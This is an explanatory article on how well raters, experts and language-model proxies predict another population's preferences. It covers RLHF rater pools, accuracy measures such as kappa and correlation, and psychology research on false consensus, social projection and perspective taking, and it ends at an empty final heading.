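# How accurately people and AI models predict what a different population would prefer

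## What does it mean to predict another group's preferences?

Predicting another group's preferences means estimating what its members would choose, approve of or object to without asking them. Doctors do this for unconscious patients, officials for the public, and market researchers for customers they haven't surveyed. The group whose preferences are being predicted is the target group, and a person or model that answers in its place is a proxy. Psychologists and survey researchers have long studied this kind of prediction. It matters to developers of AI chatbots because they shape their products using the judgments of a small number of paid raters, who often live far from the users.

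A company might train a chatbot on the judgments of raters in the United States and then release it in Brazil. If a user in São Paulo writes that she is struggling with a loss, the chatbot could wish her strength from her faith or remind her that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses this pair of replies to illustrate how two populations can want different things from the same product. If most of the American raters chose the secular reply, the user in São Paulo will tend to get that reply, even though the company hasn't asked any Brazilians which one they prefer.

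*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how researchers hired about 40 contractors to help build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and about 96% of the data was in English. The researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent the people the model would affect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) had already reported that its labelers were "more likely to be White and American", and argued that the labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect. Companies still use paid raters. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a document on a model's training and testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, but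 does not name the countries they live in.

### From a rating to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare several replies to the same prompt. If more than one person has judged the same replies, the developer then combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score any reply in a way that reproduces those choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they need the same preference data, which are the records of which reply people judged better.

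Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(reply A beats reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 75% of raters pick the secular reply over the faith-based one, the reward model fits a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 in that reply's favor, using a formula that has no term for who the raters are. In a population where only 40% would pick the secular reply, the gap should be ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4, and the faith-based reply should score higher.

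Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while the same data from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore let an AI model do part of the judging, often against a written list of principles or criteria. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Bias here means an average error in one direction, and noise, or variance, is the scatter of repeated judgments around their average. The rule presumably holds for the population the raters come from, but human ratings can also have a large bias when used to predict the preferences of a different population.

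Cost is also one reason why groups are missing from the data. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Language barriers exclude other groups. The law can also exclude groups indirectly, because OpenAI could not hire by demographic criteria and instead asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Some countries have few or no respondents. By the count in *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, PRISM has nine respondents from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe, though Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that recruiting members of small or hard-to-reach groups is costly, slow and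 sometimes impossible. Some people, such as patients in a coma or generations not yet born, cannot answer at all.

A group can also take part in a study without its preferences being recorded, if none of the replies on offer express them. Zhang and colleagues showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, and let them choose among replies that expressed contrasting values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The English replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, a region that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, four replies sampled from a model included none that leaned traditional or security-minded, so a rater who would have preferred such a reply could not have chosen one.

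### Three kinds of proxy

The most common proxy is a rater whose own opinion someone else applies to everybody. She has not agreed to speak for others and may not know that her opinion is used this way. Experts often serve as this kind of proxy. In the data that Aroyo and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*, trust-and-safety experts and a demographically mixed crowd of American raters judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe (30% of all conversations, against 4% for the reverse).

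Whether a gap like that counts as an error depends on whose judgment the developer wanted. The InstructGPT team said it was aligning the model to its own preferences as researchers, and it screened contractors partly for agreement with them. The target group was therefore the research team, and the contractors were its proxies. According to Coyne, a developer who wants the community's view can use either a representative pool of people who report their own opinions or people who are good at detecting what the community thinks.

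In vicarious annotation, raters predict how members of another group would label an item. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as a grid with one row per item and one column per rater outside the group Z. Each cell holds that rater's prediction of how a member of Z would label the item. If one group can reliably predict another's labels, a developer can recruit fewer people from the second group. If no group can do this, getting representative labels requires recruiting from every group.

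In practice the two kinds of rating get mixed up, because many instructions don't specify whether raters should give their own view ("Is this offensive?") or guess at other people's ("Would most people find this offensive?"). The InstructGPT contractors had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a contractor could read this as a question about company policy, her own standards or the community's standards. A dataset collected this way probably contains ratings based on each of these readings.

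The remaining kind of proxy is a language model. A developer or researcher can have it answer as a described person (a simulated respondent) or build it from one real person's earlier answers (a digital twin). The model can also estimate a group's view directly, without role-play. For example, Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic.

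To check any of these proxies, researchers need direct judgments, which are the answers members of the target group give when asked for their own views. Direct judgments are imperfect because people sometimes answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing preference data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A proxy may therefore disagree with such data because the respondents had no real preference to predict.

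### Four targets

"What the group wants" can mean several things. Suppose people rate the faith-based reply from 1 to 7. A hospice chaplain choosing words for one patient needs that patient's own rating. A company choosing a single default reply for a whole country may need only the group's average rating, which is what Amin and colleagues have their proxies estimate. To learn how many people would find the reply intrusive, the company needs the share of the group that gives each rating, not just the average. To decide whether Brazil should have a different default from the United States, it needs the difference between the two groups.

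A proxy can predict one of these targets well and another badly. In the invented example below, four people in the north of a country and four in the south rate the same reply. Three proxies predict each person's rating, and their predictions are listed in the same order as the ratings.

| | North | Average | South | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 |
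| Flat proxy | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Shifted proxy | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Mirrored proxy | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 4 |

The mirrored proxy gets both averages, the spread and the north–south difference exactly right, but it predicts individuals badly, giving the highest prediction to the person with the lowest rating. The shifted proxy is off by one point for every person and for both averages, but it ranks people correctly and reproduces the north–south difference. The flat proxy matches the northern average, but it shows no spread and doubles the north–south difference.

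Improving performance on one target can reduce accuracy on another, as *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes for simulated respondents. If 70% of a group would answer yes to a question, a proxy that always answers yes is correct for 70% of individuals but gets the spread of answers badly wrong. A proxy that answers yes at random 70% of the time reproduces the spread, but it is correct for only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of individuals.

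*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compares digital twins with the people they simulate, in experiments where different participants saw different versions of a task. The twins often gave a plausible estimate of the average difference between versions but carried very little information about individual respondents. Even on the task where the twins helped most, 1,000 human answers combined with the twins' answers would have been at most as informative as 1,072 human answers alone.

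### Measures of accuracy

The table shows the five measures that recur in this literature, calculated for the flat proxy over all eight people. Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa need categories, so a rating of 4 or more counts as approval.

| Measure | Definition | Flat proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Share of cases where proxy and person give the same answer | 4/8 = 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0 |
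| Correlation | How closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | 4 / √(22 × 8) ≈ 0.30 |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the misses | (2+1+1+2+3+2+0+1)/8 = 1.5 |
| Mean squared error | Average of the squared misses | (4+1+1+4+9+4+0+1)/8 = 3 |

Chance agreement is the rate at which two sources would agree if each kept its overall approval rate but assigned its approvals at random. Half of the people approve, and the flat proxy predicts approval half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correlation is a fraction. To get the numerator, each person's distance from the overall average is multiplied by the prediction's distance from its own average, and the products are added up, which gives 4. The denominator is the square root of 22 × 8, where 22 and 8 are the two sums of squared distances.

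Mean squared error gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does. The mirrored proxy's mean absolute error is 3, twice the flat proxy's, but its mean squared error is 10, more than three times the flat proxy's. Researchers also use mean squared error for estimates of a group's average, partly because it splits into separate terms for bias, variance and the correlation between different proxies' errors.

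Correlation ignores a constant error, so the shifted proxy has a correlation of 1 even though every prediction is wrong. Correlation also depends on what it is calculated across. The flat proxy's 0.30 comes entirely from the difference between north and south, because its predictions do not vary within either region. A similar problem affects comparisons between studies of digital twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) correlated twins with humans across people, one question at a time, and got an average of about 0.20. An earlier study reported a much higher figure, but it correlated across questions, one person at a time. A model can get a high correlation that way just by predicting which questions draw high answers from almost everybody.

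Peng and colleagues also report accuracy, defined as 1 minus the mean absolute error divided by the range of the scale. Over 19 studies the twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by the same language model without any information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The flat proxy in the invented table, which uses no information about anyone beyond their region, reaches 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75.

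Percentage agreement is most misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. If the target group finds 95 of 100 comments acceptable and 5 offensive, a proxy that calls every comment acceptable agrees with the group 95% of the time but misses all 5 offensive ones. It is therefore useless to a developer who wants to catch offensive comments. Chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

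Real ratings can show the same pattern in milder form. Pandita and colleagues studied how Democrats, Republicans and independents judged the offensiveness of comments on cable-news videos. On average, 82% to 87% of each group's raters agreed with their own group's majority, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, was only 0.14 to 0.21. Part of the reason is that the majority share is high even by chance. If six raters decided by tossing coins, an average of 66% would be on the majority side.

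Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when answers hardly vary. When the purpose is to learn what a population prefers, disagreement among raters is also part of the answer. Coyne argues that agreement statistics are the wrong quality check in that case, and that a developer should report the share of raters who said yes instead of the majority verdict. If 60% of Brazilians would prefer the faith-based reply and 40% the secular one, a proxy that reports only "faith-based" omits the preference of the other 40%.

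## Does judging others by oneself help or mislead?

The easiest way to guess what other people want is to use one's own preferences as evidence, which psychologists call social projection. An American rater guessing how Brazilians would like a chatbot to comfort them, for example, probably starts from the reply she would like herself. Whether this makes her guess more accurate depends on how well her preferences predict theirs and how much weight she gives her own.

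### The false consensus effect

Much of the research goes back to an experiment by Ross, Greene and House in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). Eighty Stanford students came to what they thought was a study of communication techniques. The experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and told them they would get their credit even if they refused. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. When the students then estimated what their peers would do, those who had agreed thought that 62% would agree, while those who had refused thought that 67% would refuse.

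This is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view or make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. They need not think they are in the majority. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but his estimate is probably still higher than the spectators'. The effect can also occur when only one group is wrong. Since 60% of the students agreed to wear the board, the estimate from those who agreed was almost exactly right, and nearly all of the error came from those who refused.

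Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in questionnaires. In one story, a supermarket asks a customer for permission to use her unscripted praise in a television commercial. Students who would have signed the release expected 76% of their peers to sign, while students who would have refused expected 57% to sign. Another questionnaire covered 34 traits, habits and expectations. The difference went in the predicted direction for 32 of them, but only about half of the differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. Questions about everyday activities such as playing tennis showed no clear effect.

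In 1985, the psychologist Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies. They found a highly significant effect of moderate size, according to *False Consensus Effect*, a summary by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári. The effect was larger when participants judged only a few items and when they estimated other people's choices before stating their own. The summary also cites later studies that found the effect among lobbyists and journalists. Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated the 1977 research in *Many Labs 2* (2018), and FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists this one as successful.

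Mullen also studied contestants on *Play the Percentages*, a television game show that paid people for guessing how much of the studio audience could answer a trivia question. As the psychologist Brett Pelham recounts for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, contestants who knew an answer consistently overestimated how many others knew it, even though this cost them money. Carelessness is therefore not a good explanation for this error. Pelham suggests that people partly rely on what their friends think, and friends tend to be alike. People may also find it comforting to believe that others agree with them.

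Another reason is that people can interpret the same question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect for questions that leave more room for interpretation. A student who refuses to wear the sandwich board may be imagining mockery, while one who agrees may be imagining a harmless half hour, and each may assume everyone else imagines the same thing. Raters who judge whether a comment is "offensive" or a reply "helpful" have at least as much room for interpretation.

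### Why projection can be rational

Ross and colleagues treated the gap between the two camps as a bias. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that correct statistical reasoning also produces a gap, because the two camps have different evidence. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains the argument with an urn that holds blue and red chips in unknown proportions. Someone who draws a blue chip should expect a higher proportion of blue chips in the urn than someone who draws a red one. Similarly, a person's own preference is a sample of one from the population she belongs to.

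Suppose a Brazilian woman wants to estimate how many Brazilians would prefer the faith-based reply to the secular one. She has no idea, so she considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then learns the preferences of n people, k of whom prefer the faith-based reply, her best estimate of the share is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 1/2. Her own preference is the first data point, so n becomes 1. If she prefers the faith-based reply, k is also 1 and the estimate rises to 2/3. If she prefers the secular one, k is 0 and the estimate falls to 1/3. Two Brazilians with opposite preferences and no other data should therefore give estimates 33 points apart. At least one of them must be wrong about the true share, but neither has made an error in reasoning. The gap in the sandwich-board experiment was 29 points.

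Her own preference should count for much less once she knows what other people think. Say ten other Brazilians tell her their preferences, and six prefer the faith-based reply. Her estimate should be (7 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 8/13, or 62%, if she prefers it too, and 7/13, or 54%, if she does not. Her own answer is one of eleven, so it should move the estimate by only 1/13, about 8 points, however the other ten answered.

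Projection can also be useful in practice, because most people are in the majority more often than in the minority. A person with nothing else to go on does best to assume that she is in the majority every time. Krueger and Clement had students estimate how many adults would agree with various statements. On average, the estimates correlated at only 0.07 with the real percentages. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01, so projection accounted for practically all of the estimates' accuracy. The students' own answers were a better guide to the population than their estimates, correlating at 0.18 with the real percentages.

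In *Do we know others' visual liking?* (Niimi and Watanabe, 2014), participants rated how much they liked objects such as cars and chairs, and predicted the average rating from other participants. Their predictions were no more accurate than their own ratings would have been if used as predictions.

### When consensus is truly false

Dawes showed that a gap can be rational, but people might produce the same gap without reasoning statistically. To test this, Krueger and Clement used a stricter measure of bias and gave people information that should have shrunk the gap.

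The measure is the correlation, across many items, between a person's own likes and her errors, where an error is her estimate minus the true percentage. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation the truly false consensus effect. Suppose actors A and B are each liked by 70% of filmgoers and actors C and D by 30%, and one filmgoer likes A, B and C but not D. If she guesses 80% for each actor she likes and 20% for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10. Their correlation with her likes is 0.66, so she overestimates the popularity of what she likes. If she guesses 60% and 40% instead, her errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. She still uses her taste as a guide but no longer gives it too much weight.

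In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each. One group received a written warning about the bias, another saw the true percentage after every estimate, a third got both kinds of help, and a fourth got neither. On every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. This gap averaged 13 points without help and 9 points with both kinds, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The truly false consensus correlation was small, averaging 0.16, but it did not shrink with help. It was 0.12 without help and 0.22 with both kinds. Seeing the true percentages reduced the average error in the estimates from about 22 points to 19.

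The students also had no sense of how typical they were. Those with unusual answers projected them onto the population just as strongly as those with typical answers, and so showed more of the bias. If a developer asks raters to guess what the public thinks, the raters with the most unusual views will therefore probably make the most biased guesses, because they will not know to correct for how unusual their views are.

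The second experiment tested whether people give a stranger's answer the same weight as their own, as they should if both are random members of the population. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many others would agree. Each then learned how one other student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. The students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their final estimates, while the stranger's answer made a difference of less than 10. The students expected the stranger to project about as much as they did themselves, but they did not correct their own estimates. This was partly reasonable, since people can have more trust in their own answer than in one shown on a screen, and the experimenters had in fact invented the stranger.

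In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed, and gave a new estimate each time. The table shows the gap between the estimates of students who would have worn the sign and those of students who would have refused, alongside the gap that Dawes's formula allows.

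| Other people known to have agreed | Gap allowed by the formula | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

By this standard the students did not project too much at first, but they kept projecting when they had much better evidence. The uniform prior is a lenient standard, because someone who already has a rough idea of the true share should give her own answer less weight from the start.

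The students made an even larger mistake with the other people's answers. After 20 out of 20 people had agreed to wear the sign, the formula puts the share who would agree above 90%, whatever the student's own choice. Students who would have worn the sign estimated 67%, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. Another 97 students did the same task with colored chips. They also adjusted too little, but reached 84% after 20 blue chips. Three-quarters of them left their estimate at 50% after the first chip, as if a sample of one were uninformative. The students in the sandwich-board task evidently didn't treat their own choice that way, though it is also a sample of one. This is good evidence that people don't use anything like Dawes's reasoning to make their estimates, even when the size of the gap happens to fit it.

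Both accounts may be partly right. According to *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, people's own preferences affect their predictions in two ways. They serve as a starting belief that further evidence can correct, and they also persistently bias people's choices. The starting belief resembles what Dawes had in mind, and the persistent bias resembles what Krueger and Clement found.

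### Averaging many guesses

Developers rarely rely on a single rater, and averaging can remove much of the error. *You know what's on our shopping list* (Nelson, 2014) describes a survey of 397 people about 18 supermarket items. People who had bought laundry detergent on their last trip guessed that 69% of the other respondents had too, while non-buyers guessed 29%. The true figure was 42%. Buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers for all 18 items, but the averages of everyone's guesses for each item had a correlation of 0.95 with the true percentages.

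The errors canceled because the respondents were guessing about one another, so the guessers included buyers and non-buyers in the right proportions. For detergent, the average guess was 0.42 × 69 + 0.58 × 29 ≈ 46%, only four points above the actual 42%. If 80% of the guessers had been buyers, the average would have been 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 29 = 61%. Adding more guessers from the same group would not have helped, because they would also have been mostly buyers. Raters in one country who guess about users in another have the same problem whenever the two countries have different tastes.

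### Projecting onto a different population

Dawes's formula doesn't apply directly to an American rater predicting what Brazilians prefer, because she is not a random draw from Brazil's population. Her own preference is evidence about Americans, and it is evidence about Brazilians only to the extent that replies popular in one country tend to be popular in the other.

Suppose a reply's popularity in Brazil differs from 50% in the same direction as its popularity in the United States, but by half as much on average. Starting from a uniform prior over the reply's popularity in the United States, an American rater who likes it should estimate that 67% of Americans and 58% of Brazilians like it. An American who dislikes it should estimate 33% and 42%. The justified gap between the two raters' estimates is therefore 33 points for the United States and 17 points for Brazil. If popularity in the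 two countries were unrelated, both raters should guess 50% for Brazil. If Brazilians tended to dislike what Americans like, the raters should predict the opposite of their own taste.

In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987), participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school or their own spouse. Hoch calculated how much weight each participant should have given to their own attitudes, given what else they knew about the target. Among those predicting the average consumer, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting a spouse. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) reports that the predictions correlated at 0.08 with the average consumer's actual preferences and at 0.51 with a spouse's.

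Sixty-five percent of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied even more on their own attitudes. This was often true even of people who already overestimated how much others agreed with them, because they had trouble finding better information and using it consistently. Hoch's result therefore supports projection onto people like oneself, but raters judging for users unlike themselves are probably more like the students who had to predict the average American consumer's attitudes.

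People can project too much even when they know the target well. Scheibehenne and colleagues had 58 couples predict each other's ratings of 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. Predictions were correct 57% of the time when the partners had the same preference and 31% when they differed; chance alone would give 25%. When preferences differed, the older couples, who had been together for about 41 years on average, gave their own rating as their prediction for their partner 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the younger couples.

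Partners gave the same rating on about 34% of items among the older couples and 35% among the younger ones, so people would have been correct that often if they had always predicted their own rating. The older couples' actual predictions were correct 36.5% of the time and the younger couples' 42%. After four decades together, the older couples did only about two points better than they would have by always predicting their own ratings, at least for the unfamiliar items in this study.

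People project less onto groups they don't belong to. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) reviewed studies that compared how people describe themselves with how they describe a group. Over 48 studies, the average correlation was 0.46 for groups people belonged to and 0.13 for groups they didn't, according to *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008). People projected more onto their own group when experimenters had invented it than when it was real, perhaps because they know nothing else about an invented group.

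These correlations measure how similar people think a group is to them, which may have little to do with how similar it really is. A correlation of 0.13 would be about right for a group with very different preferences and far too low for a group with nearly the same ones. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement cite, people showed truly false consensus when estimating their own gender's responses but not an out-group's. People therefore seem to overproject mainly onto in-groups, and they may well assume too little similarity with out-groups.

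### Assuming too much difference

Someone who sets her own preference aside, perhaps because an experimenter has asked her to imagine the other group's view, has to base her guess on something else, often a stereotype. For example, an American who thinks of herself as secular and of Brazilians as devout might guess that 90% of Brazilians would prefer the faith-based reply when the true figure is 60%. She has ignored her own preference for the secular reply, which was a hint that many Brazilians might prefer it too.

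People may see a group as less like themselves when they view it as a rival. In a study by Riketta, students rated themselves, students of their own subject and business students. Those who saw little conflict between the two groups tended to ascribe their own traits to the business students, while those who saw a lot of conflict ascribed the opposite traits to them. Riketta and Sacramento then tested whether the perceived relationship was the cause, in two experiments that presented two groups as either cooperating or competing. One used invented work teams and the other used the psychology departments of two real universities. In both, participants judged the other group to be more similar to themselves when the groups were presented as cooperating. Two groups can compete because they want the same thing, so rivalry is a poor reason to assume that their preferences differ.

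People also tend to think that others are worse than themselves. Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, in *A Meta-Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, found that people consider others more prejudiced than themselves by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, although results varied greatly between studies. Some of this difference may come from people understating their own prejudice. The finding is compatible with the false consensus effect, because a prejudiced person can give a higher estimate of others' prejudice than an unprejudiced person does, even if both estimates are too high. A rater who thinks this way might expect other people to tolerate comments that she finds offensive, and so underestimate how many would object.

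Other errors have little to do with the self. In *The role of social projection in consumers' commonness fallacy*, Basu, Zhu and Savani (2022) asked 405 Americans to choose between an ordinary Milky Way bar and a less common dark-chocolate version, and to predict what others would choose. Of the participants, 54% chose the ordinary bar, but the average prediction was 66%. People who chose the ordinary bar overestimated its share by 18 points, while those who chose the dark one overestimated it by 4. Projection can explain the difference between the two groups. But even participants who scored low on a measure of projection overestimated the ordinary bar's share by about 11 points, apparently because they assumed that people prefer whatever is most common. Averaging more people's predictions cannot remove this kind of error, because most people err in the same direction.

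## Does imagining another person's view make predictions more accurate?

In some of the experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), participants who tried to put themselves in another person's shoes predicted other people slightly less accurately than participants who received no such advice. Psychologists call this perspective taking, and it is an obvious way to try to reduce projection. An American rater, for example, could picture the grieving user in São Paulo and ask which reply would comfort her. When the researchers described the experiments to 336 online workers, about 68% expected the perspective takers to predict better, and 16% expected the other group to.

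### Starting from one's own view

When people try to imagine another person's view, their estimates often stay close to their own view. Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people use their own view as a starting point, or anchor, and move away from it in small steps until they reach an estimate that seems plausible for the other person. A range of estimates usually seems plausible, so they stop at the end of that range closest to their own view.

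In one experiment, 61 students in Vancouver drank Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and most believed they could taste the difference. They then estimated what percentage of their fellow students could tell the drinks apart without being told which was which. Students offered no prize guessed 64.8% on average, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate guessed 54.4%. Of 32 students who had earlier tried the blind test, 50% were right, the rate expected from guessing. The prize presumably made people spend longer adjusting their estimates away from their own experience.

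Hurrying people had the opposite effect. Participants listened to voicemails that could be sincere or sarcastic, such as praise for a comedian. They knew whether the caller had really enjoyed the show, but the recipient did not. Participants with no time limit expected the recipient to hear sarcasm in 50% of cases when the caller had had a bad time and 45% when the caller had had a good time. Participants who had three seconds to answer expected it in 66% and 28% of cases. Time pressure therefore widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 38, although the recipient had no way to tell the messages apart.

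Another experiment tested the stopping rule. Some participants estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. When participants knew the writer had a bad experience, the plausible range was 59% to 73% and the average estimate was 61%. When they knew the writer had a good experience, the range was 64% to 78% and the average estimate was 78%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the participants knew.

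Not all psychologists accept this account. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) describes a rival theory in which people use their own view and the other person's at the same time, and cites experiments in which people considered another's view very early. Epley and colleagues expected anchoring to matter less for close friends, whose views people already know, and for very different groups, where a stereotype may come to mind first. An American rater guessing about Brazilians may therefore start from her idea of Brazilians instead of her own taste.

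### Twenty-five experiments

If people adjust too little, telling them to imagine the other person's view should make their predictions more accurate. Eyal and colleagues tested this in 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers in pictures and videos by identifying emotions from faces, eyes or body postures, telling genuine smiles from fake ones, or detecting lies. In the next nine, they mostly made predictions about a romantic partner or a stranger they had just chatted with, such as how much that person would like certain activities, films, jokes or works of art. The last experiment compared imagining the other person's view with asking them about it.

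Participants generally followed the instruction to imagine the other person's view. In the first 15 experiments, they reported trying harder to do so than the control groups and took longer to answer. Over all 25 experiments, however, they were less accurate than the control groups by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). An average participant in the imagining groups would have ranked at about the 41st percentile of the control groups.

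The evidence that imagining another person's view doesn't improve accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it reduces it. One experiment with fake smiles found a significant loss of accuracy, but a replication found a significant gain. Three experiments asked couples to predict each other's answers to nearly the same list of about 20 opinion statements. Imagining raised the average number of exactly correct predictions from 4.9 to 6.0 in the first experiment, but lowered it from 4.6 to 4.0 in the second and from 4.9 to 4.0 in the third.

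Earlier research could easily make imagining another person's view look more helpful because of how researchers chose their questions. Suppose a study asks Democrats to predict Republicans' views only on issues where the parties are known to disagree. Anything that makes the Democrats project their own views less will then improve their score, even if they have learned nothing about Republicans. A fair test must also include issues on which the parties agree, so that people score well only if they can tell where the parties agree and where they differ. Eyal and colleagues therefore avoided tasks selected for disagreement, and measured projection separately from accuracy when participants predicted preferences or opinions.

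The researchers used one task to check that their instruction reduced egocentrism. In a story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Someone who relies too much on their own knowledge will give the red container too high a probability. Imagining Vicki's view lowered that probability, for instance from 39% to 28% in one experiment. The researchers left this task out of the pooled result on accuracy because less egocentrism automatically meant a more accurate answer.

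Later work has mostly agreed with them. Damen and colleagues describe a repetition of the voicemail study in which participants first had to state what the recipient knew. Doing so did not make them less likely to assume that the recipient would hear the sarcasm. *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* concludes from earlier research that perspective taking helps reduce egocentric bias but does not reliably increase understanding.

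Some evidence suggests that perspective taking can improve accuracy. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which it helped people tell generous partners from selfish ones, but the partners were hypothetical and the correct answers were the researchers' own judgments. A talk abstract, ERIM's *Perspective Taking and Mind Reading Accuracy*, reports that people are more accurate when they think about themselves as abstractly as an observer would. This technique is more specific than imagining another person's view, and it seems to apply mainly to guessing how others see oneself.

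### Couples who imagined and couples who asked

The final experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for an average of 10 years. One partner predicted the other's answers, on a seven-point scale, to 20 statements about things such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and a control group used whatever strategy they liked. Random guessing would get about 2.9 of the 20 answers exactly right.

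| What the predictor did | Correct out of 20 | Expected to get correct | Average miss on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 | 1.46 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 | 1.15 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 | 1.21 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 | 0.88 |

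Predictors who imagined their partner's view did not differ significantly from the control group in how many answers they got right, but they did differ significantly in how far off their predictions were on average. Asking clearly helped, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. Predictors who asked about half of the statements did no better than the control group on the other half. The questionnaire was designed to cover unrelated opinions, so answers to a few questions might reveal more about the rest when preferences are related.

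Even the predictors who asked about every statement got fewer than half the answers exactly right, probably partly because they heard their partner's opinions in words and had to turn them into numbers. The conversation may also have changed some opinions, since partners who had discussed all the statements gave somewhat more similar answers afterward.

People had little idea which method worked. Their confidence ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, and the control group expected more than twice as many correct answers as it got. So a rater's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can predict what another group wants.

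### Why less egocentrism need not mean more accuracy

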